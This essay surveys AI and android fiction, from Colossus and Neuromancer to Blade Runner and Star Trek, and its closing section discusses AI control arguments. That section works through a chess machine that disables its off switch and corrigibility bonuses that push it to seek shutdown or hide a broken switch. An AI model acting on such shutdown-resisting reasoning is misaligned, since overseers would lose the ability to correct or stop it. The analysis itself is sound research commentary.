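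The machine predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" Jones was less sure and ended his novel with "Never?" In the second novel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a religious sect worships the computer. Forbin helps disable it, using instructions from Mars, then learns that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians. In Dellinger's summary of the third book, people switch Colossus back on for protection. They have given up their other defences, so even a successful rebellion leaves them worse off.

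### "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"

Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also begins with rival defence computers. The United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer called AM to manage a world war that has become too complicated for people. They keep adding to the machines until their tunnels run through the whole planet. One day AM becomes conscious, links its parts together and uses the war's data to kill everyone except four men and a woman.

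When the story opens, AM has been torturing these five for 109 years. It keeps them from ageing and from killing themselves. AM tells the narrator, Ted, that it hates humans. Ted thinks this is because people gave it a mind but built it only for war, so it can think for ever but can't do anything with its thoughts. It can't move, explore or belong anywhere.

Ted is an unreliable narrator, since he insists that AM has altered every prisoner's mind but his, and AM could have given him that belief. Still, AM states its hatred directly, and its treatment of the prisoners leaves little doubt. Hatred explains the killing and torture better than it explains the merger, because Ellison doesn't show the separate machines hating anyone before they join.

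Frankenstein's creature thought one companion would cure his misery. AM has absorbed the only other beings like itself, which leaves it with nobody to talk to except its victims. At the end, Ted and the woman, Ellen, catch AM unprepared and kill the other three, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM can't bring the dead back. Ted is now the last person it has, so it turns him into a soft, mouthless thing that can't harm itself.

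### *Neuromancer* and the Turing police

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), people have seen the danger and set up the Turing Registry, named after Alan Turing, to license AIs and limit how intelligent they may become. Its officers, the Turing police, work across borders under international treaties. A dead hacker, whose mind survives as a recording, says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", and that Turing will wipe any that tries to make itself smarter.

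Tessier-Ashpool, a reclusive family company, owns two AIs. Wintermute, in Berne, plans and makes decisions, while Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro, has a personality and can store the personalities of others. They are two halves of what could be one much greater mind. Their hardware keeps them apart, but Wintermute wants to unite them.

Wintermute can't do so alone. Somebody has to speak a password to a computer terminal in the family's mansion, on a space station, and Wintermute is built so that it cannot know the word. At the same time, a hacker has to break through the company's electronic defences. Although the law limits its intelligence, Wintermute can hire people with the hands, voices and criminal skills it needs.

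Wintermute hires Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer work. It pays for the repair and has the surgeons put slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries. It will neutralise the poison only if he finishes the job. Molly, a bodyguard with blades under her fingernails, goes into the mansion. Their boss, Armitage, is a personality that Wintermute has built over what was left of the mind of Corto, a soldier broken by a disastrous American raid on the Soviet Union. When Corto's own personality returns, Wintermute lets him die.

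Three Turing officers arrest Case for conspiring to enlarge an AI. One of them, Michèle, compares him to people who once dreamed of making pacts with demons, and asks what he expects to get for it. Case has no good answer except that he needs the poison removed from his body. Wintermute then kills all three officers by taking over machines in the park around them. The shotgun wired to an AI's forehead doesn't work well as a safeguard if the AI can kill the police before they report that it should be fired.

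Neuromancer doesn't want to unite with Wintermute. It tries to keep Case in a simulated world with a copy of his dead girlfriend, but he chooses to leave. In the mansion, Case tells Lady 3Jane, a daughter of the family, that nothing will ever change for her unless she gives up the password, and she gives it up. By then he is acting partly from rage, and neither he nor Wintermute knows what the united mind will do.

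Wintermute's wish to unite seems to have come from 3Jane's mother, Marie-France, who commissioned the AIs and wanted the family to live in partnership with them. Her husband disagreed and murdered her. Case infers that she built the compulsion to unite into Wintermute. If he is right, Wintermute is carrying out her plan by breaking limits that other people imposed, and the Turing police are guarding against the family as well as the machine.

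The united AI doesn't attack anyone. It tells Case that things are the same as before, and that it has found another of its kind through old radio signals from the Alpha Centauri system. This doesn't prove the police were wrong to worry, since it killed several people to come into existence and nobody could now stop it if it changed its plans.

### Why they combine

Colossus has the clearest reason to combine. Its assignment is to prevent nuclear war, which it can do far more reliably with the other side's computer, Guardian, than against it, and the two governments had given their machines nearly the same assignment. The two computers need no shared grievance, unlike Čapek's robots, who united worldwide as a race with human masters in common. Wintermute has a drive to unite, probably given to it by its maker, and would presumably follow it even if union served no other purpose. AM gives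 reasons for what it did after joining with other computers, but not for joining them.

These differences affect what could have prevented each union. Kinder treatment might have helped with AM, which was miserable because it had a mind and no use for it, but would have made no difference to Colossus, which resents nothing. To stop Wintermute, someone would have had to find and remove the compulsion, and the woman who could have told them about it was dead.

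Rivalry between governments was a major cause of the trouble in the first two cases. Each side had to build its computer because the other might be building one, as with Butler's mill owners and their engines. Secrecy also stopped the governments from agreeing on safeguards, and Forbin meets Kuprin only after the machines have taken control. The essay *Colossus* adds that the film appeared a few months after the first connection between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so linking distant machines was new to audiences.

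In *Neuromancer*, governments have agreed on the rules that Forbin and Kuprin lacked, and the Turing police enforce them. Wintermute gets past the police with the help of a hacker, a bodyguard and an heiress who is tired of her family.

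## Replicants and Data: reproduction as a claim to rights

Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) is built around doubt about whether destroying an artificial being wrongs it, a question the Turing police in *Neuromancer*, published sixteen years later, never discuss. Rick Deckard hunts escaped androids for the San Francisco police and earns a bounty for each one he kills. Before he finishes his last job, he tells an android, Rachael Rosen, that she is really alive, though not legally.

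### Short lives and escape

Dick's androids are made of flesh. After a war has poisoned the Earth with radioactive dust, the United Nations gives a free android to everyone who emigrates to the colonies. A television advertisement promises a return to "the halcyon days of the pre-Civil War Southern states" and offers androids as body servants or field hands. Some androids kill their employers and flee to Earth. Deckard supposes they want "a better life, without servitude". One has become an opera singer.

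Deckard identifies androids by testing for empathy, which they are supposed to lack. According to the police file on Roy Baty, who planned the latest escape, he took drugs in the hope of giving androids the shared religious feeling that humans get from a machine called an empathy box. He failed because his makers had deliberately left out the capacity for it, and the police use that same lack to decide who may be killed.

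The androids can be cruel, though. Pris, one of the fugitives, cuts the legs off a spider to see whether it can manage with four, and smiles while John Isidore, the man sheltering her, begs her to stop. Isidore is a "special", a human whose genes the dust has damaged. Specials may not emigrate, and even those who accept sterilisation no longer count, in effect, as part of mankind. The government in Dick's novel already denies some humans full human status because it judges them unfit to reproduce.

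Rachael is the legal property of the company that made her. She tells Deckard that androids live for about four years because engineers never worked out how to replace their cells, and adds drily that this at least stops humans from running off with them. She also says that androids can't bear children, and asks whether that is a loss, since she has no way to tell. By her own count she has slept with nine bounty hunters, because the company has found that most of them can't kill androids afterwards. Deckard still kills the last three fugitives. Rachael insists that androids have no loyalty to one another, but the opera singer was her close friend for almost two years. It's hard to say whether she is protecting other androids or the company's products.

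Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) calls the androids replicants and makes their short lives a safeguard. A police captain explains that the designers expected replicants to develop their own emotions after a few years, so they gave the newest model, the Nexus-6, only four years to live. Roy Batty (the film's spelling) comes to Earth with a few others to make the manufacturer, Eldon Tyrell, extend their lives. Like Frankenstein's creature, he wants something only his maker might be able to give. Tyrell says every method he knows would be fatal, and Batty kills him.

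The four-year limit makes some sense as a means of control. It gives replicants little time to learn or organise, and if the company stopped production, none would be left four years later. It also works without their cooperation, whereas Asimov's robots could reason their way around their Laws. But it kills obedient replicants along with rebellious ones, gives Batty his reason to escape, and leaves those who are about to die with little to fear from punishment.

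Batty's last act counts against the designers' worry that emotions would make replicants dangerous, too. With minutes left to live, he watches Deckard hang from a roof, tells him that to be a slave is to live in fear, and pulls him to safety. The designers may have been right about Tyrell's murder, but Batty's feelings about life also lead him to save Deckard, which nobody has ordered him to do.

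### The child in *Blade Runner 2049*

In Denis Villeneuve's sequel, *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), the industrialist Niander Wallace has taken over Tyrell's business. His replicants have no fixed lifespan, and he sells them as unable to disobey. One of them, K, hunts older models for the Los Angeles police. After killing a replicant called Sapper Morton at a farm, he finds a box of bones buried there. They belong to a woman who died giving birth, and a serial number on one bone shows that she was a replicant. She was the film version of Rachael, who had run away with Deckard.

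K's superior, Lieutenant Joshi, orders him to destroy all the evidence and kill the child. She tells him that the world is built on a wall that "separates kind", and that telling either side there is no wall would start a war or a slaughter. Ferrier, in *Objects of Desire and Biopower in Blade Runner 2049*, suggests that she may be most afraid of humans, who could panic and attack first. Ferrier adds that the children of replicants presumably wouldn't inherit the programming that makes their parents obey. Joshi's fear is therefore reasonable, but her remedy is worse than Victor Frankenstein's, because he tore apart an unfinished body and she wants K to kill someone in their late twenties who has done nothing wrong.

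Wallace wants the child alive so he can learn how to make replicants breed. "Every leap of civilization was built off the back of a disposable workforce," he says in a speech reproduced in MovieQuotesandMore's *Blade Runner 2049 Best Quotes*. He complains that he can make only so many replicants and needs trillions to settle the stars.

Wallace's arithmetic is right only in the very long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his factories make a million adult replicants a year and none of them dies, while a separate breeding population starts at a million and doubles every 25 years. The breeding population takes nearly 190 years to catch up, though after 500 years it numbers about a trillion, against 500 million from the factories. Meanwhile, somebody has to bring up the children, who can't work from their first day as K could. And if Ferrier is right about the programming, Wallace would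 be populating other worlds with people who had no built-in reason to obey him.

Freysa, who leads an underground movement of replicants, was at the birth. She concluded that if one of them could have a baby, they were more than slaves and could be their own masters. Her movement falsified the records to hide the child, whom it now hopes to reveal to the world. SF Encyclopedia's *Blade Runner 2049* identifies the lost child as a messiah, a common figure in Dick's work. But Freysa also asks K to kill Deckard, the child's father, in case he leads Wallace to the movement. She could defend killing him as a wartime necessity, which is close to how Joshi defends killing the child.

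The child turns out to be Ana Stelline, who designs artificial memories for replicants. She lives in a sealed room because of an illness and apparently doesn't know who her parents were. She says that replicants have hard lives, so it is kind to give them good memories, and that Wallace needs her work "to maintain a stable product". Replicants expect her to free them, but nobody in their movement has asked whether she wants to lead a revolution, and her well-intentioned work helps keep them manageable.

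When Joshi orders K to kill the child, he hesitates and says, "To be born is to have a soul, I guess." Ferrier carefully separates three beliefs that K might hold:

- Everyone who is born has a soul.
- Whoever was not born has no soul.
- Whoever was not born might have no soul.

The first belief doesn't imply the second, just as all dogs being animals doesn't mean that cats aren't. Ferrier thinks K holds the first and probably the third. The police need the second, because only that belief makes it easy to justify killing replicants like Morton. If the third is true, K may have been killing beings with souls throughout his career.

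K comes to believe that he is the child, and he lies to Joshi that he has carried out her order. He then learns that the childhood memory he relied on is Stelline's and that he was made in a factory. Strange Horizons observes that he is downcast at not being special but still saves Deckard. In doing so he defies Wallace and ignores Freysa, and he dies as a result. K may have needed to believe he was born before he could start disobeying, but he makes his most independent choice after learning that he was manufactured.

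### Data's hearing

Data, an android officer on the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, doesn't want to rebel. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take him apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data thinks Maddox doesn't know enough to do it safely. He worries that even if the facts in his memory survive, what it was like to live through them may not. When Starfleet insists, Data resigns, but Maddox argues that Data can't resign because he is Starfleet's property.

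Maddox asks whether anyone would let the ship's computer refuse a refit. That assumes Data is property like the computer, which is what Maddox has to prove. Data makes a better comparison, with the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, whose artificial sight is superior to human sight. He asks the captain, Jean-Luc Picard, why Starfleet doesn't require every officer to have their eyes replaced, and Picard has no answer. Data concludes that Starfleet can make such a demand of him precisely because he isn't human.

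The local legal officer, Phillipa Louvois, first rules for Maddox, citing an old precedent, and Picard challenges her. According to TrekCore's synopsis, she has too few staff for a hearing, so Picard must defend Data, and the first officer, William Riker, must argue against his friend. If Riker holds back, she will rule for Maddox at once.

In *Star Trek*, Riker has Data bend a steel bar, removes Data's forearm, and finally switches him off (DeCandido, 2011). He argues that a man built Data to serve human needs, and that another man has just shut him down. The demonstration is impressive but proves little, because strength and a detachable arm have nothing to do with rights, and a doctor can make a human being unconscious with an injection. Riker's more serious point is that someone made Data for a purpose. Picard answers that parents also make their children, out of their own DNA, and don't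 own them.

Picard asks Data about the things he packed when he thought he was leaving, including his medals and a small portrait of a dead crewmate with whom he was once intimate. They have no practical use. Picard then asks Maddox what a being needs to be sentient, and Maddox lists intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Maddox has to admit that Data is intelligent, and Data shows self-awareness by explaining that the hearing will decide his rights and perhaps his life. Neither man can prove whether Data is conscious.

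The argument that decides the case is about numbers. During a recess, Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, tells Picard that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work, a passage quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Picard Ruins Star Trek’s Most Powerful Moment*. She adds that an army of Datas would mean whole generations of disposable people. Maddox has said he wants to build hundreds of androids, or thousands if necessary. Picard tells the court that one Data is a curiosity but thousands would be a race, and asks Louvois whether she is prepared to condemn Data and all who come after him to "servitude and slavery".

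Picard's argument reverses Victor Frankenstein's fear of multiplication, because Picard worries about what people might do to a race of created beings rather than what that race might do to people. Making more androids can't in itself give them rights. If one Data is a mere tool, so are a thousand. But it does make a mistake about their status much worse. If there is a 10 per cent chance that androids of Data's design are conscious, then with one android Starfleet would be taking a 10 per cent chance of enslaving one person. With 10,000, the chance would still be 10 per cent, because either all of them are conscious or none are, but Starfleet would be risking the enslavement of 10,000 people.

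Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property. She doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, and thinks he should be free to explore the question himself. The ruling is sensible given this uncertainty, because wrongly deciding for Data would delay some research, while wrongly deciding against him might kill a person. Great Books Guy (2024) doubts that the research needed Data, and asks whether Maddox could have learned enough from Lore, an earlier android the crew had found in pieces.

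Data then formally refuses the procedure, but tells Maddox to continue his research until he knows enough for Data to consider taking part. Data is still willing to cooperate with humans once he has the right to refuse, but that right doesn't protect every android. In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), the Federation has built a workforce of simpler androids, and it bans all androids after saboteurs make these workers attack a shipyard on Mars.

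### Data's daughter

In "The Offspring" (1990), Data returns from a cybernetics conference, shuts himself in a laboratory for weeks and builds a daughter. He calls her Lal, Hindi for "beloved", according to Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012). Picard is annoyed that Data didn't consult him, but Data replies that nobody else on board consults the captain about having children. Picard has already defended Data as a person, which makes it hard to deny him something that people ordinarily do, although Picard could object that building a superhuman child in a Starfleet laboratory differs from ordinary parenthood.

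Data also lets Lal choose her own sex and appearance, a choice he never had. She chooses to look like a human girl. School goes badly because she is too advanced for the younger children and too awkward for the older ones. Data then sends her to work in Guinan's bar, where she can watch how people behave.

Admiral Haftel wants to move Lal to a research station because he thinks a starship is the wrong place for her and that Data's company may hold her back. He also points out that Data and Lal are the only androids of their kind, and that a single attack on the ship could destroy both. This is his best reason, but it supports separating them only if Starfleet's interest in having androids outweighs Lal's interest in having a father. Haftel could also have offered Data a post at the station. The Tor.com review *Star Trek* (2012) calls his inspection a show, since he never seriously intends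 to leave her on board.

When Haftel orders Data to hand Lal over, Picard tells Data to stay where he is. He accuses the admiral of accepting that the androids are sentient while ignoring their freedom. The earlier ruling let Data refuse to be dismantled, and Haftel respects Data's right to his own body while still treating the next android as a Starfleet project.

At the thought of leaving, Lal feels real fear, an emotion Data has never had, and the strain makes her brain fail. Haftel joins Data in trying to save her and is deeply shaken when they can't. Before she dies, she tells Data she loves him, and he says he can't feel it in return. He copies her memories into his own brain. If feeling gives a being its claim on others, Lal had a stronger claim than Data, who had needed a hearing to establish his.

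### The hybrid child in *Battlestar Galactica*

Humans have a much better reason to be afraid in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004 to 2009), where the Cylons, machines that people built, have returned in human form and killed nearly everyone. Each model exists in many copies, and a Cylon who dies near the right equipment wakes up in a new body. But Cylons cannot have children with one another, and many of them believe God wants them to. When a Cylon named Sharon becomes pregnant by Helo, a human officer, her people see the child as their future.

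Laura Roslin, the president of the surviving humans, decides that Sharon must have an abortion. She changes her mind when the unborn child's blood cures her cancer. After the birth she has a doctor tell the parents that their daughter, Hera, is dead, and secretly gives the baby to a foster mother. Roslin treats the child first as a threat and then as a medicine, and she never thinks the parents have a say.

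At the end of the series, the survivors settle on our Earth in prehistoric times, and Hera becomes an ancestor of everyone now alive. Viewers who were sure that Cylons had no rights learn that they are descended from one. Freysa hopes to reveal Stelline to prove that replicants can have a future of their own, whereas Hera removes the difference between humans and Cylons. Stelline might do the same for humans and replicants, because *Blade Runner 2049* leaves open whether Deckard is human. If he is, and if Stelline can have children, then humans and replicants belong to one species by the usual biological test.

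### Does giving birth show that a being has rights?

Freysa's inference doesn't work as it stands, because the ability to reproduce is neither enough to give a being rights nor necessary for having them. Bacteria and Dneprov's metal crabs reproduce, but people don't owe either of them freedom. Many people can't have children, and nobody thinks they have fewer rights. Newborns can't have children yet, but they are already entitled to a great deal of protection.

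History gives even less support to the idea that reproduction earns rights. In 1662 the colony of Virginia passed a law under which a child was free or enslaved according to the condition of its mother, so slaveholders claimed the children of enslaved women as property. After the United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808, slaveholders there relied mostly on births to increase the number of people they enslaved. Freysa takes the birth as proof that replicants can't be property, but Wallace, like the slaveholders, sees a cheaper way to get more property, and the birth itself doesn't show that he is wrong.

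Several critics complain that the film endorses Freysa's view. The historian Lavinia Maddaluno, in Cambridge University Press' *Reproduction in Blade Runner 2049*, writes that the film places humanity "not in the mind, but in the womb", since its replicants can already think and feel as people do. Lady Science's *The Dead Space Between the Stars* calls this a very limited answer to what it means to be human. The Geek Anthropologist's *Replicants and Reproduction* (2017) considers gaining status by bearing a child a tired trope. The complaint is fair to Freysa and Joshi, who both think the birth changes everything, but less fair to the film as a whole, since its most admirable character, K, was made in a factory and has no children.

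Real Life's *Immaculate Contraption* asks why a replicant should care whether it came from a womb or a factory. The essay contrasts replicants with the theorist Donna Haraway's cyborg, which, unlike Frankenstein's creature, doesn't expect its maker to complete it with a mate. If replicants only wanted more of their kind, they could seize Wallace's company and run the production themselves. But an army can easily guard or bomb a factory, while parents can have a child in a farmhouse. Giving birth would free replicants from depending on their maker, whether or not it proved they had souls.

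The best defence of Freysa is probably political. Ferrier draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished a sovereign's old power to put subjects to death from the modern state's management of a population's health, births and growth. In Ferrier's view, replicants live under the first kind of power, since the police kill the ones they don't want. If replicants could have children, they would become a population, with a history they could hold against the people who rule them. This explains why Joshi is so alarmed by one set of bones. But Foucault also thought that modern states use racism to decide which populations may die, so becoming a population would not guarantee replicants better treatment. It would give them more power to claim rights, but would not show that their claim is just.

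Treating reproduction as a claim to rights also has a biological defence. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing, including a plant, pursues a good of its own and so has worth apart from its usefulness. Botz-Bornstein (2021) reads the birth in *Blade Runner 2049* as the moment when inorganic life becomes organic. Together, these ideas would make the birth a real change in the replicants' status. But replicants are flesh and blood from the start, and Morton was pursuing his own good on his farm before K arrived. Taylor was also reluctant to say that plants have rights, so worth of this kind would hardly be enough to free a replicant from slavery.

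Birth might also be indirect evidence that replicants feel pain, because a body similar enough to ours to carry a baby probably has a similar nervous system. This evidence would be useful if their feelings were in doubt, but viewers who have watched Batty die or K lose his only companion have little doubt left, so the birth adds little to what they already believe.

### Does refusal?

Refusal suggests that a being wants something, but its reasons for refusing are much more informative, since even a locked door can keep people out. Data can explain what he might lose, compare his case with other officers' and name the conditions under which he would agree. Someone could program a machine to recite all this, so his words alone don't prove that he is conscious. His useless keepsakes are harder to dismiss as programming, because he chose them years before he had anything to gain from them.

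The significance of refusal also depends on what one thinks rights are for. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. By that test Batty has a strong claim because he is terrified of dying, while Data's is weak because he has no emotions at this point in the series. A follower of Immanuel Kant would rank them differently, because Kant thought a person's dignity comes from the ability to choose actions by reason, which Data has to an unusual degree. Louvois's ruling is closer to Kant's view, since she protects Data's choice without deciding whether he can be hurt.

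Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), argue that two beings deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way, and that being artificial isn't a relevant difference. An artificial being with the same mental and social life as a human would therefore have the same rights. They also reject the idea that makers may do what they like with a being because it owes them its existence. Parents couldn't justify killing a happy nine-year-old by saying that they would never have had him without that option. By the same reasoning, Tyrell couldn't justify the replicants' four-year lifespan by saying that he would not have made them without it.

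Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, takes the opposite side in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). She argues that it is a mistake to treat robots as persons, because people own them and decide what the robots want. Without defending the enslavement of somebody like Data, she says engineers should avoid making machines to which anyone would owe moral duties. This is good advice for Maddox before he builds thousands of androids, but it can't settle what Starfleet owes Data, who already exists. Alquist was in a similar position in *R.U.R.* when the robots Primus and Helena offered to die for each other, and he let them go without first working out what he owed them.

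Treating refusal as the test for rights would also reward makers for preventing it, since Wallace could avoid owing his replicants anything by designing them never to refuse. Steve Petersen's "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) defends something like this design, arguing that it could be permissible to build robots who are persons and who truly want to do our chores, since they would be getting what they want. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply to this kind of view that a being with human-level moral status should be able to see its own worth and to reconsider the values its makers gave it. When Joshi asks K whether he is telling her no, he says he wasn't aware that was an option. On Petersen's view, Joshi would need to know whether K likes his work, but Schwitzgebel and Garza's view implies that Wallace has wronged K by making it so hard for him to ask himself that question.

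## How the stories relate to arguments about controlling AI

In Blade Runner 2049, Niander Wallace sells his replicants as unable to disobey. People who work on computers have doubted since the 1950s that anyone could promise obedience from a machine cleverer than its owner. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the earliest doubters, borrowed from stories to explain their doubts, but their arguments don't depend on the stories.

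### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing gave *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He thought machines could learn from experience and would soon surpass people. They would never die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

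Turing's reference to Butler fits only loosely. Butler's engines gain power because people keep building them and come to depend on them, while Turing's machines gain it by learning from one another. Turing also doesn't explain why machines that think better than we do would want to run things, or why we would let them. He could have taken the second reason from Butler's Erewhonians, who expect people to give up their independence for comfort.

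Turing was partly teasing his audience. According to *Irony with a Point*, he was thinking of intellectuals, who would be afraid of losing their jobs. He told them they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Forbin's team has this job and fails at it.

### Wiener and literal-minded magic

Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took Butler more seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, which people had used to dismiss Butler. His counterexample was a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the man who wrote it.

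Wiener worried mainly about the speed of machines. He wrote that we may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only long after it has done it. Goethe's apprentice, for example, might have drowned before finding the right charm if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. Wiener's modern version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner could switch the factory off at any time but doesn't know that he needs to. Wiener compares this to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he can't feel where his legs are.

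Wiener also took from the stories the idea that magic grants wishes exactly as worded, whatever the wisher meant. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a father wishes on a talisman for £200. His son dies in an accident at work, and the employer sends the family £200. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener expects learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game on points may do so in a way that loses the country.

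The monkey's paw isn't a very good example, though. A holy man enchanted it to show the folly of defying fate, so it seems to grant wishes in the cruellest way available. A merely literal talisman might have produced the £200 from a forgotten debt. Wiener's other example, a jinni from the *Arabian Nights* who has sworn to kill whoever frees him, is also malicious rather than literal-minded. Wiener's argument is better than these examples because it doesn't require malice. An instruction that leaves out something people care about is enough to cause trouble if the machine acts too fast for anyone to correct it. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

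Wiener thought slavery contained a similar problem. Owners wanted slaves who were clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a Greek philosopher, enslaved by a duller Roman, who ended up directing his master. Sixty years later, Dihal made much the same point about stories of AI revolt. When Wiener mentioned *R.U.R.*, he focused on the managers' wish for a subordinate who never talks back and left out the massacre.

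*God and Golem, Inc* also contains a method for machines to reproduce, quite different from von Neumann's. Von Neumann's machine needs a description of itself, whereas Wiener's copier only needs to observe how the original behaves. It feeds the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and into a set of simple standard units. It then multiplies the unknown machine's output by the output of each unit and averages the result over time. The average is the amount of that unit the copy needs:

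- amount of a unit = average of (unknown machine's output × that unit's output)

If the averages for three units are 2, 0 and −1, the copy is twice the first unit minus the third. This works because Wiener chose units whose outputs have a standard strength and are unrelated to one another, so each average reflects only that unit's contribution. The copier can set its dials from the averages without human help. Small errors make each copy slightly different. Since a copy can serve as the next original, these differences pass on and the machines can evolve.

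Wiener knew that people would find this disturbing. He said that the Inquisition would have punished anyone who claimed to make such machines, unless they could convince a powerful patron that they could turn base metals into gold, as he said Rabbi Loew of Prague had convinced the emperor Rudolf.

### The European Parliament's resolution

Legislators have cited the stories too. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose new laws, traces the dream of intelligent machines in its opening recital through Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion's statue, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. Members passed it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

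The monster and the golem have no legal role in the resolution, which deals mostly with issues like insurance, registration and jobs. Asimov's Laws have a slightly larger role. Members apply them to the people who design, produce and operate robots, reasoning that nobody can turn the Laws into machine code. That claim is too strong, since Vanderelst and Winfield did program a version of the Laws, though a fragile one.

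The resolution calls for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". An annex asks engineers to make robots' actions reversible where possible, calling reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". It also asks them to fit obvious kill switches that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives", a large loophole that Forbin could have used to defend building Colossus without an off switch.

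In an earlier draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation", and perhaps its survival. Parliament's final text keeps the reference to Frankenstein's monster and the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term, but omits the warning about control and survival.

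Parliament had also commissioned a study from a French legal scholar, Nathalie Nevejans, whose *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016) criticizes the draft. She thinks that the golem and later novels have taught Westerners to fear robots, while the comic-book robot Astro Boy taught the Japanese to like them. But she also thinks the fear is now "rooted in reality", and points to warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. These warnings show that the fear has spread beyond fiction, but whether it is justified depends on the reasons behind them.

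Nevejans's firmest advice was against making robots legal persons on the basis of science fiction. Parliament nevertheless asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for paying for damage they caused. More than 150 experts protested in an open letter, complaining that Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Euronews, 2018).

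The complaint is only partly fair. The draft did include speculation about robots becoming self-aware, but companies are legal persons too, and nobody thinks they have feelings. The proposal was mainly a way to make sure victims got paid, and a better objection is that insurance could also do this. Parliament itself opposed legal personality for AI in 2020.

### The chess machine

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known modern argument about controlling AI in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In Bostrom's version, many intelligent agents, not only monstrous ones, are likely to try to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help with a very wide range of aims. These are instrumental goals, like Colossus's control of its missiles.

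Omohundro's example is a machine that plays chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its only aim is to win as many games as possible in the next 100 days, and that it wins six a day. Its owners plan to switch it off after ten days, but it could spend one of those days trying to disable the switch.

| What happens | Games won |
|---|---|
| The machine plays on, and its owners switch it off after day 10 | 60 |
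| It disables the switch and plays for the other 99 days | 594 |
| It tries to disable the switch and fails | 54 |

Trying is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 2 per cent, because it raises the average result from 60 games to about 65. The machine tries because that average is higher, not because it fears death, as HAL does, or has a grievance against its owners. By the same reasoning, a second computer that let it win seven games a day would be worth having, and its aim gives it no reason to consider whose computer that is.

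The machine would also have a reason to protect the aim itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes someone trying to make a chess robot play draughts as well. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thinks this reason may be more fundamental than self-preservation, since software can make exact duplicates of itself. A machine loses little by being switched off if a copy of it will keep winning games. Few characters in the stories see it like that, and Roy Batty would get little comfort from knowing that the factory was making another Roy Batty.

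The argument holds only if the machine plans, knows about the switch and has some way to affect it. Its aim must also extend beyond shutdown, and nothing in that aim can count against resisting. If a machine's only aim is to win today's game, turning it off after the game doesn't interfere with that aim.

Bostrom is fairly careful and writes of what agents are "likely" to pursue. Omohundro was bolder in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, where he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". This comparison brings a villain back into an argument that had done without one. Bostrom objects even to the word "drives", because it suggests an urge. He points out that filing a tax return serves most people's aims, but we wouldn't say that people have a drive to file one.

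### Corrigibility

The obvious remedy is to give the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Researchers call an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down corrigibility. "Corrigibility" (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, says a corrigible system should let its programmers change it or turn it off, and shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. The system should also repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and build the same readiness into any new system it makes.

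The chess machine shows why this is hard. Suppose it earns one point per win, and its owners add a bonus for being switched off after day 10. By then it has 60 points, and playing on to day 100 would bring its total to 600.

| Bonus | Total if switched off | What the machine has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 560 | Disable the switch, for a total of 594 |
| 600 | 660 | Get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its owners |
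| 540 | 600 | Neither |

With a bonus of exactly 540, the machine does equally well whether or not it is switched off, so it won't spend a day on the switch. But if the switch breaks by itself, repairing it would take time away from chess and gain the machine nothing, so the machine leaves it broken and doesn't mention it. Soares and colleagues found this kind of weakness in the approach, and none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

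Asimov ranks obedience above survival, which avoids having to weigh the two in points. But this works only if nothing ranks above obedience, and in Asimov's stories human safety does. Wiener had noted a related limit in *God and Golem, Inc.*, that a fail-safe device, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks, protects people only against dangers someone has already thought of.

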